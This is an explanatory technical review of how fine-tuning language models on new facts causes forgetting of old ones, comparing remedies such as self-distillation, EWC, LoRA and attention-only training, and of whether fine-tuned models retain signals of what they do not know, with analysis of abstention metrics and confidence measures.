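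Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two fragments of a name-like name with fragments of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity at the last layer to measure how similar the model's representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Held-out drop, 10,000 new facts | Held-out drop, 1,000,000 new facts |
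|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points | about 4 points |
| Two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points | not tested |
| One fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points | not tested |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points | about 39 points |

Learning a million facts about random identifiers did less damage to old ones than learning 10,000 facts about places with plausible names. This suggests that, for the support assistant, product names resembling ordinary names would do more harm than serial numbers, though Kaplan and colleagues tested only places.

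The result is strong evidence that a learned habit of answering does not cause the forgetting, since the model learned that habit just as well from the identifiers. But the held-out questions were all ones the model could answer, so a stronger tendency to answer need not have caused errors on them. The habit may still explain why models invent answers to questions they never could answer, as Kang and colleagues found.

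Training on unfamiliar facts probably does harm in two ways, by damaging similar old facts and by teaching the model to answer when it should abstain. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues provide good evidence for the second in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on several versions of an instruction dataset, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 abstentions. The versions differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model could recall. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The model abstained on 214 when all the claims it had trained on were familiar, on 13 when half were, and on 4 when none were. The training answers with unfamiliar claims also contained somewhat fewer claims overall, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

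The case against limited capacity is weaker than it looks, because the experiment may never have come near the limit, though the same is true of nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. Recording which of roughly 200 countries a place belongs to takes about 8 bits, so a million answers take up about one megabyte, while the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters take up about 3 gigabytes at the usual precision. Capacity is also connected to interference. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap slightly, and the features then compete for finite space, so a fuller model would presumably have more interference.

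### How a new fact overwrites an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of storage and recall. Each subject *x* has a key *k*<sub>x</sub>, the vector with which the network represents it. Each answer *y* has a direction *u*<sub>y</sub>, which determines how strongly an internal state favours that answer. The memory is a single matrix *W*, which adds up one product for each stored fact, and the score of an answer comes from multiplying the matrix by the key:

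$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the stored answer for subject *x*. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the memory holds only the fact that Milan is in Italy. Let Milan's key be (0.6, 0.8), Italy's direction (1, 0) and Greece's direction (0, 1). Milan's score for Italy is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and its score for Greece is 0.

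Now fine-tune on a new subject *j* with answer *a*. One training step changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^{\top}$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the right answer and lowers the answers that the model wrongly favoured. Its effect on the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* is a product of two numbers:

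$$\text{change in } s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the new key and the old one. The example compares two new subjects that both belong to Greece, Bergadena with key (0.8, 0.6) and a random identifier with key (0.8, −0.6). It uses an unrealistically high learning rate of 1 so that a single step is enough.

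| | Bergadena | Random identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with Milan's key | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |
| Probability of Italy before the step | 72% | 50% |
| New subject's scores after the step | Greece 0.72, Italy 0.24 | Greece 0.50, Italy −0.50 |
| Milan's scores after the step | Greece 0.69, Italy 0.31 | Greece 0, Italy 1 |

The model learns the new fact in both cases. After learning about Bergadena, however, it also puts Milan in Greece.

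Real overlaps are much smaller than 0.96, but they accumulate over many new facts. Kaplan and colleagues show that the disturbances partly cancel and leave something like random noise, which grows with the sum of the squared overlaps, *S*<sub>h</sub>. They estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where *m*<sub>h</sub> is the lead of the right answer over the runner-up before fine-tuning, *d* is the number of dimensions and *g* is a decreasing function. By this formula, 10,000 new facts with an overlap of 0.1 do as much damage as a million with an overlap of 0.01, because *S*<sub>h</sub> is 100 in both cases. The formula would also explain why MaybeKnown facts suffer more, if the right answer has a smaller lead there.

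Kaplan and colleagues intend the formula to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. Even that ranking depends on how one measures overlap. If the cosine similarities in the earlier table were the overlaps, *S*<sub>h</sub> would be about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The formula would then predict more damage from the identifiers, but they did less. Much of the measured similarity is probably common to all subjects in the same kind of question and doesn't help the model tell one fact from another. The explanation seems right in outline, but those similarities are not a sound basis for forecasting the damage from a particular dataset.

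### Some lost facts are only hidden

A model that answers wrongly may still retain the old fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on biographies of two sets of invented people, A and B. Each set's attributes came from its own list of possible answers. The model was then fine-tuned on 500 new people, without replaying any old biographies.

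When the new people's attributes came from both lists, accuracy on A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's list, accuracy on B stayed mostly stable, but accuracy on A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Accuracy on A then partly recovered as training continued, and later declined slowly. The training data covered only the new people, so the recovery must have come from knowledge still in the model.

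Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to similarities between the questions. Questions about people's hometowns share most of their wording, so their keys share a component. If all the new answers come from one list, every update pushes that component towards that list, shifting the old facts too. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now favours answers from the wrong list. Subtracting the average shift from the model's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which comes from changes specific to each fact.

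The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that holds the length of an internal vector fixed. As the common shift grows, the part of the vector that identifies each fact must shrink. This hinders the model once it starts to learn the new facts one by one, and training then reverses the shift.

The same collapse and recovery appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after fine-tuning on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. After fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift remains useful in this case because a product's name hints at what kind of company makes it, so training never reverses the shift. Support transcripts are probably more like the product data. Most of the old facts were still in the model, however,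 and it could recall them again when Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

These results qualify a finding by Kaplan and colleagues. In their experiment with a million name-like places, the model's score on held-out facts fell by 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or identifiers, so they concluded that the choice of answers has little effect on forgetting. Their training data always included known facts with ordinary answers, which may have kept the model's answers from all shifting towards the new ones. Without such facts, the choice of answers can evidently matter a great deal.

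### Keeping the outputs close to an earlier copy

To let the model learn new facts without losing old ones, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. The training loss has two parts:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{distillation loss}$$

The task loss is the ordinary SFT penalty for giving the training answer a low probability. The distillation loss penalizes the model being trained (the student) for departing from a frozen earlier copy (the teacher). For a training example with *n* tokens, it is

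$$\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_j^{\text{teacher}}\,\big\|\,p_j^{\text{student}}\bigr), \qquad p_j = \mathrm{softmax}(z_j/\tau)$$

At each token position *j*, *z*<sub>j</sub> is the model's raw scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns them into the probabilities *p*<sub>j</sub>. The KL divergence compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's, and dividing the sum by *n* averages it over the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues then average over the examples in the current training batch, so the method needs no stored examples of old facts beyond those already in the training data.

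The temperature τ controls how much the less likely tokens count. Kaplan and colleagues set it to 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the penalty concentrates on the most likely tokens. The factor τ² rescales the loss to match. They set the weight λ to 1. Lower values allowed more forgetting, and higher values slowed the learning of new facts.

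The teacher was the model trained on the known group for one epoch and then frozen. At that point it had learned the question format but none of the new facts. Using the model before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed learning and gave the worst held-out accuracy, probably because the penalty then also made it harder to learn the new format. Teachers trained for more than one epoch protected the old facts less well.

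With this loss, the model learned almost as many new facts as with standard SFT, but held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak. None of the methods that act on the weights came close:

| Method, at its best setting | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay (pulls weights towards zero) | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| L2 penalty (pulls weights towards the earlier copy) | 0.809 | 0.949 |
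| EWC (the same, but more strongly for important weights) | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Self-distillation | 0.908 | 0.934 |

Two further experiments, using 10,000 places with name-like identifiers, support the view that self-distillation works by reducing interference. In the first, Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the representations of held-out places moved at a middle layer, as one minus the cosine similarity with their starting position. This drift reached about 5% within the first epoch in every condition. It then rose to 11% under standard SFT, but stayed near 5% with self-distillation and when the new places had random identifiers. In the second, they restricted the penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, 0.05% of the vocabulary, and forgetting was still only about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points, the same as under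 standard SFT. Evidently, preventing forgetting requires preserving the balance between plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece.

Other methods called self-distillation can give quite different results. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a teacher that sees the correct answer in its prompt and whose weights slowly follow the student's. Training Qwen2.5-3B this way on tool-use tasks lowered its TruthfulQA score from 58.6% to 52.8%, about as much as standard SFT did (52.2%). With an older method, which trains the student on answers it generates itself, the student kept its original score but learned less of the new task. The newer method may have protected so little because its teacher changes with the student and so gives it no fixed reference.

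*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) found that replay did not easily solve the forgetting of memorized facts, but that mixing random or generic text into the training data greatly reduced it. This seems to make the model store facts in earlier and more varied layers, where later training disturbs them less.

### Why penalties on the weights do worse

The failure of EWC (elastic weight consolidation) is the most surprising result in the table, because EWC is designed to protect old knowledge. It gives every weight θ<sub>i</sub> an importance *F*<sub>i</sub> and penalizes moving important weights away from their earlier values θ<sub>i</sub>*:

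$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

The importance values come from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on old data are to each weight. Developers usually can't access the pre-training data, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated the values from a sample of the known group. This sample should have suited EWC quite well, since the held-out questions were of the same four kinds.

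In the Milan example, an update along Bergadena's key (0.8, 0.6) harms Milan, but an update of equal size along the identifier's key (0.8, −0.6) does not. EWC penalizes both equally because it squares the change in each weight before multiplying it by the importance, which removes the minus sign. Better importance values would not help, because the harm to Milan depends on how the changes combine, and the penalty adds them up one weight at a time.

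Kaplan and colleagues similarly argue that a uniform penalty, whose size depends only on the new key and not on its overlap with old keys, must be strong enough to hold back useful changes too if it is to protect the old facts. When they strengthened EWC until held-out accuracy reached 0.869, the model learned only 44% of the new facts.

Self-distillation instead penalizes changes in the probabilities of Greece and Italy. The held-out questions are not in the training batch, so the penalty can only protect them indirectly. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this works because held-out subjects have representations similar to those of subjects in training. An update that doesn't change the answers for other cities will tend not to change Milan's either.

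LoRA did best of the weight-based methods at 0.834, but this is still far below 0.908. A lower-rank version, which allows smaller changes, did slightly worse at 0.814. Developers who choose LoRA to avoid side effects can't rely on it to protect old facts when the training data contain many new ones.

### Training only the attention layers

Some developers want a model to learn a format or style but don't need it to learn the new facts. For this purpose, Kaplan and colleagues tried updating only some of the layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

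| Layers updated | New facts | Known facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All, trained on known facts only | not in training | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Attention-only training preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This doesn't show that attention layers can't store facts, since the small model in Palit and colleagues' main experiments had no feed-forward layers and learned thousands of them. The effect may therefore depend on the learning rate and the length of training.

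The paper by Kaplan and colleagues also contains an unexplained contradiction. An appendix says that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only training a single component works. But in the paper's figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, training the whole block does slightly better than training any single component. The appendix passage appears beside the results for the two larger models, so developers should test the method before using it on models of that size.

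### Ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts are scattered through instructions and answers. They used a language model to find the factual content and write test questions about it, and measured held-out accuracy on 229 questions that the model knew well. They reported how far each method ended below 0.869, the highest accuracy that any of the three runs reached:

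| Method | Final accuracy | Below the shared peak | Change from the run's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 0.795 | 7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 0.852 | 1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 0.860 | 0.9 points | +4.3 points |

The standard SFT run itself reached that peak, after three epochs. It then lost 17 questions, ending 6 below its starting point. Stopping after three epochs would have avoided the loss. The other two runs ended at their own highest points, so they hadn't forgotten anything overall. The effect is in the same direction as in the controlled experiments, but its size is uncertain with so few questions.

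Neither remedy seems to lower answer quality much. On 200 instructions, a language model judge picked the self-distilled model's answers over reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard SFT and 47.2% for attention-only training. The untrained model's score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% from run to run, so the gap between self-distillation and standard SFT could easily be noise.

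Kaplan and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Larger models may represent similar names more distinctly, which would reduce the interference, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

Kaplan and colleagues did not measure abstention, calibration or refusals. Their main outcome was accuracy on facts the model already knew, so self-distillation could preserve those facts while the model became more likely to invent others. This is a serious possibility because the teacher learned the question format from 8,000 questions that all had definite answers. It may already have become less likely to abstain, and the penalty would then train the student to match it. The penalty might preserve calibration better, because it acts directly on the model's probabilities, but the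 teacher's calibration on the training questions limits how well it can do so.

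## Does a fine-tuned model still know what it does not know?

A fine-tuned model probably still knows, at least partly, what it does not know. Language models carry internal signals of whether they recognize a subject, and fine-tuning can make a model abstain less often without necessarily erasing those signals. But the main study to argue that the signals survive uses a test that can't quite show this. One of the remedies it compares also raises honesty scores by making the model abstain on almost every question.

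### The case that only expression is damaged

Shi, Wang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that a model's internal signals of what it does not know survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model's honesty then fell markedly on FalseQA, a set of 4,730 questions. Half of these rest on a false premise, and the other half are answerable questions built from the same templates. A false-premise question might ask how long a salmon's legs are.

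Shi and colleagues then retrained the damaged model on examples that teach it to say "I don't know" when a question is beyond its knowledge. Its honesty recovered after only 60 gradient updates (small adjustments to its weights). They took this fast recovery as a sign that the model had never lost the ability to tell what it knew from what it didn't.

They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Theirs were logistic regressions, which turn the activations *h* at one layer into a probability:

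$$P(\text{unanswerable} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}}$$

Training a probe finds the direction *w* and the offset *b* that best separate the two kinds of question. AUROC was high at every layer, both for probes trained on the fine-tuned model and for probes trained on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one with *w* and *b* unchanged. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results.

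The transferred probes still worked, which suggests that fine-tuning neither scrambled the distinction between the two kinds of question nor moved it to a different direction. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages self-expression but leaves self-knowledge intact.

### What the probes could be reading

FalseQA is a poor test of that conclusion because, like SelfAware, it has labels that don't depend on the model. A question about a salmon's legs has a false premise for every model, so a probe could detect false premises perfectly without showing whether the model is aware of gaps in its own knowledge.

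*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* makes a similar objection to probes that predict errors. Llama-3-8B's error rate on one set of factual questions was often close to 0 or 100% within a subject area, so a probe could predict many errors just by recognizing the subject area. The proposed correction is to subtract what the question alone reveals:

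$$\text{self-awareness} \approx \text{score of the full probe} - \text{score from the question alone}$$

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a simple version of this control, a classifier trained only on the word sequences in the text. On most of the well-known sets of true and false statements it tests, this classifier does little better than chance, so successful probes on those sets must rely on more than wording. Shi and colleagues' main experiments don't include this baseline. FalseQA's shared templates reduce the clues in the wording but probably don't remove them.

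A convincing probe should also fail when the model no longer has the knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) checked this with a probe that identifies which of several candidate answers a model recognizes as correct. Across eight models, it found the recognized answer with 70 to 87% accuracy, compared with 28 to 40% for items the models didn't know. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level of unknown items after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge.

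Shi and colleagues' conclusion needs a similar check because fine-tuning can erase facts a model had learned, as the interference experiments showed. A model with intact self-knowledge would have to detect these new gaps in its knowledge. FalseQA can't test this, because its false premises stay false regardless of which facts the model has lost.

### Signals that affect what the model does

A signal that a probe can decode may play no part in the model's answers, so experiments that alter the signal and measure the effect are better evidence. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

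They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four entity types, some components were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" component was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, but they also affected abstention in the chat model. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the 2-billion-parameter model abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the component's direction from the weights greatly reduced abstention. Strengthening the "known" component had a smaller effect overall, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

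The interventions were large, roughly twice the size of the activations they changed, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The results are still good evidence that the signal exists before chat training and that chat models use it.

Base models seem to have the signal without expressing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, tested several models on UnknownBench, which combines FalseQA with two sets of questions about invented concepts. The abstention difference was only 1.5 points for the base version of Mistral-7B and 36.4 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 2 7B, it was 0.3 points before chat training and 15.4 after.

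Chat training may therefore connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know", and later fine-tuning could undo the connection. Chat training could plausibly do this by making the model abstain by default unless it recognizes the subject. Fine-tuning only on definite answers might then weaken the default without affecting recognition. This would fit Shi and colleagues' theory well, but neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested the effect of further task fine-tuning on a chat model.

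The Gemma results also give a reason to doubt the FalseQA probes. In Gemma, the components that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, which makes sense if the model has to process a name before it can recognize it. The FalseQA probes worked at every layer, which suggests that they relied at least partly on the wording of the questions.

### Familiar subjects can mislead the signal

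A default that the model overrides when it recognizes a name would fail when the model knows the subject but not the fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this error is common and hard to detect. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. If it names a birthplace for an obscure person, it has no such association and is guessing.

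To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-word probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a guess otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 guesses.

The best probe separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for association-driven errors was only 0.69. The probability of the answer did not separate association-driven errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.49). The model's internal states during these errors closely resembled those during successful recall. The errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and only 1% of answers about those with the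 fewest.

Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to abstain on 1,000 questions where it had guessed and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of those where it would have guessed, but on only 28% of those where it would have made an association-driven error. It also abstained on 29.5% of questions it could answer. When they trained it to abstain on association-driven errors instead, it abstained on only 33% of new ones.

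The gap between 82% and 29.5% suggests that abstention training can use an internal signal instead of only teaching the model a phrase. But the signal indicates whether the model is recalling something, so it should work much better for the obscure botanist than for a famous person. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) similarly finds that when a model has the relevant knowledge, the internal signs of a true answer come mainly from information flowing from the question to the answer. Otherwise, they come from patterns in the answer itself.

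A probe that works on one set of questions may not work on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applied probes that detect factual errors to other medical question sets, and AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another. A high AUROC on FalseQA is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe works on ordinary factual questions.

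### Restoring neurons to their earlier values

If only expression is damaged, a repair might need to change only part of the model. Shi and colleagues designed one called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), which uses 128 examples of honest behaviour and 128 examples of the new task. A neuron here is a group of weights within one layer. The repair has five steps:

1. Calculate how important each neuron is for honesty and for the task. Importance is the average squared gradient of the loss, the same kind of measure that EWC uses.
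2. Rank the neurons in each layer by a priority score that favours those important for honesty but not for the task, and select the top half.
3. Measure how far fine-tuning moved the selected neurons in each layer, relative to their original size, and keep the 40% of layers where they moved most.
4. Return the selected neurons in those layers to their values before fine-tuning. This affects 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the weights.
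5. Adjust the restored neurons so that they work alongside the neurons that keep their fine-tuned values.

The priority score of neuron *k* in layer *j* is

$$r_{j,k} = s_{j,k}^{\text{hon}} \,\log\frac{s_{j,k}^{\text{hon}}}{s_{j,k}^{\text{task}}}$$

where the two *s* terms are its importance for honesty and for the task. A neuron with importance 4 for honesty and 1 for the task scores 4 × log 4, or about 5.5. If both values are 4, it scores 0, so HCNR is likely to leave it alone.

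The last step is necessary because neurons act together. Suppose a layer adds two inputs that are always equal, each with an original weight of 1, and fine-tuning raises both weights to 1.5. HCNR returns the first weight to 1 but leaves the second at 1.5 for the sake of the task. The output is now 2.5 times the input instead of the original 2. Lowering the restored weight further, to 0.5, brings the output back to 2. HCNR calculates such corrections with

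$$c_{j,k} = \frac{W_{j,k}^{\text{sft}} - W_{j,k}^{\text{orig}}}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}\,H^{-1}_{:,k}$$

Here *W*<sup>orig</sup> and *W*<sup>sft</sup> are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and the Hessian *H* describes how changes to different weights jointly affect the layer's output on the honesty examples. HCNR adds up the corrections for all the neurons it did not restore and applies the total to the restored ones.

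HCNR raised the HotpotQA model's mean F1 over five abstention tests from 52.0% to 72.8% and its mean abstention difference from 31.1 to 42.6 points. HotpotQA accuracy fell only slightly, from 30.65% to 30.30%. The repair took about four minutes, less than half the time of the fastest retraining method. Results were similar after fine-tuning on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the mean abstention difference rose from 34.6 to 46.2 points. Task accuracy on MedMCQA was only about 10% before the repair, so this result is little evidence that HCNR preserves task performance.

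The choice of neurons matters less than the method's name suggests. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons but kept the compensation step, the mean difference still reached 36.3 points on the HotpotQA model and 40.4 on the MedMCQA model, so random choice achieved almost half the improvement. Without compensation, restoring the "honesty-critical" neurons left the HotpotQA model at 33.1, barely above its starting point.

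It is also unclear how much of the original honesty HCNR restores. The main comparison in Shi and colleagues' *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* has no row for the model before fine-tuning. They report in the abstract that HCNR recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty, which, taken literally, would leave two thirds of the loss. But the figure may be a relative gain over the damaged model, since mean F1 rose by 40% on the HotpotQA model and 28% on the MedMCQA model.

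### When abstaining from everything looks like honesty

Shi and colleagues compared HCNR with several remedies, including rehearsal, a form of replay that mixes a small portion of "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training. Rehearsal raised mean F1 from 52.0% to 63.7%, but the mean abstention difference fell from 31.1 to 5.7 points, so the model had almost stopped distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

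The explanation is that F1 rewards indiscriminate abstention. Suppose a model abstains on every question in a test where a share *p* of the questions is unanswerable. It flags all of the unanswerable questions, so its recall is 1, and a share *p* of its flags are correct, so its precision is *p*. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1}$$

For a balanced set, with *p* = 0.5, this comes to 66.7%. Four of the five sets are balanced. Liu and colleagues report 2,078 unanswerable and 2,072 answerable questions for NEC, which asks about invented and real concepts. They also report equal halves for FalseQA and for RefuNQ, which replaces a noun in real search questions with an invented word. Li and colleagues report that KUQ, a set of known and unknown questions, is also half unanswerable. The fifth set, SelfAware, is 31% unanswerable.

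| Test | F1 if a model always abstains | F1, fine-tuned | F1, with rehearsal | Abstention difference, fine-tuned | Abstention difference, with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 66.7% | 56.5% | 67.1% | 23.3 | 2.3 |
| NEC | 66.7% | 35.5% | 67.0% | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| RefuNQ | 66.7% | 32.4% | 66.9% | 17.1 | 6.8 |
| KUQ | 66.7% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 50.1 | 11.8 |
| SelfAware | 46.9% | 67.0% | 48.5% | 51.1 | 6.3 |
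| Mean | 62.7% | 52.0% | 63.7% | 31.1 | 5.7 |

Rehearsal's scores are very close to those of a model that always abstains, including on SelfAware, where its F1 fell by more than 18 points. A researcher who reported only F1 on the balanced sets would conclude that rehearsal had restored the model's honesty.

F1 and the abstention difference together also determine how often a model abstains on each kind of question. If *F* is the F1 score and Δ the difference, both as fractions, the abstention rate *u* on the unanswerable half of a balanced set is

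$$u = \frac{F\,(1-\Delta)}{2\,(1-F)}$$

For rehearsal on FalseQA, this gives 0.6705 × 0.9772 / (2 × 0.3295) = 99.4%. Subtracting the difference of 2.3 points gives 97.1% for the answerable half. The rates below come from the same calculation for every method, adjusted for SelfAware's proportions and averaged over the five tests. They are based on the assumption that Shi and colleagues kept each test's published balance. DPO and ORPO train a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

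| Remedy for the HotpotQA model | Mean F1 | Mean abstention difference | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 31.1 | 41% | 10% | 30.7% |
| Rehearsal | 63.7% | 5.7 | 99% | 93% | 29.2% |
| Retraining on "I don't know" examples | 70.6% | 33.4 | 91% | 58% | 27.1% |
| DPO | 71.5% | 37.4 | 90% | 53% | 29.0% |
| ORPO | 70.3% | 39.9 | 78% | 39% | 29.6% |
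| HCNR | 72.8% | 42.6 | 87% | 44% | 30.3% |

With rehearsal, the model kept most of its HotpotQA accuracy, so it evidently didn't abstain on everything. It may have learned to answer questions in the HotpotQA format and to abstain on most others.

The calculation also weakens the argument from quick relearning. In the main results, retraining on "I don't know" examples raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5% to 68.6%, but the implied abstention rate rose for both kinds of question, from 50% to 86% on false-premise questions and from 26% to 65% on answerable ones. The difference between the two rates fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points. For the MedMCQA model, the difference fell on all five tests. If the rebound after 60 updates was of the same kind, the model mainly relearned to say "I don't know" more often, which it could do without being able to tell which questions it can answer.

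HCNR clearly did better than rehearsal, but it also made the model abstain on far more answerable questions. On FalseQA, the test on which Shi and colleagues based their case for intact self-knowledge, HCNR's abstention difference was 17.6 points, worse than the damaged model's 23.3. HCNR's success on other tests does not show that the fine-tuned model had kept its self-knowledge, because the method copies original weights back into the model and so could restore self-knowledge that fine-tuning had removed.

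ORPO provides somewhat better evidence for their theory. It started from the damaged model and used none of the original weights, yet it raised the mean difference from 31.1 to 39.9 points for the HotpotQA model and from 34.6 to 44.0 for the MedMCQA model. But it used 9,000 training examples for the first and 5,000 for the second, enough that each model might have relearned the limits of its knowledge.

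Some of the extra abstention on answerable RefuNQ questions may be appropriate, as on SelfAware, because the models that Liu and colleagues tested got only 24 to 54% of them right. To find out whether self-knowledge survives fine-tuning, researchers would need to rebuild a model-specific test such as Idk for the fine-tuned model and check whether the model's internal signals and abstentions both match which questions it can still answer.

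## How does task fine-tuning change a model's confidence?

Task fine-tuning can change a model's confidence a great deal, but it doesn't always make the model overconfident. In the widest comparison, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on three tasks and applied twelve confidence measures before and after, for a total of 216 combinations. Confidence became a worse guide to answer quality in 112 of them and a better guide in 104. 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant.

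The models were BART Base, Flan-T5 Base, Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 14B. The tasks were translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions (the SQuAD dataset) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Some of the measures use token probabilities. Others compare several answers the model gives while parts of the network are randomly switched off (dropout). None of them uses the model's stated confidence.

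The researchers scored each measure with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They discarded answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracked the average quality of those that remained. With *A* as the area under the resulting curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means that the least confident answers were always the worst ones, and 0 means that discarding the least confident answers worked no better than discarding answers at random. Like AUROC, PRR measures only ranking, so these results don't show what happened to ECE.

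### The even split is probably an artefact

The near-even split between better and worse seems to come partly from the scoring. Two of the twelve measures are average token probability and average token entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens, which means its confidence is low, so a researcher has to reverse the sign of entropy before using it as a confidence score. The two measures should then rise and fall together.

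In the published results, PRR for probability and PRR for entropy change in opposite directions, by almost equal amounts, in all 18 combinations of model and task. For BART on SQuAD, PRR changed by +0.626 for probability and −0.638 for entropy. The simplest explanation is that nobody reversed the entropy scores. Six other measures follow the same pattern as entropy. Reversing all seven would change the totals from 104 improvements and 112 declines to 150 and 66.

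Average token probability has no such problem, and its results show more order than the headline count:

| Change in PRR | BART | Flan-T5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | +0.209 | +0.335 | +0.092 | +0.117 | −0.098 | +0.155 |
| Questions | +0.626 | +0.128 | +0.081 | +0.574 | +0.105 | +0.126 |
| Maths | −0.467 | −0.473 | −0.257 | −0.292 | +0.129 | +0.220 |

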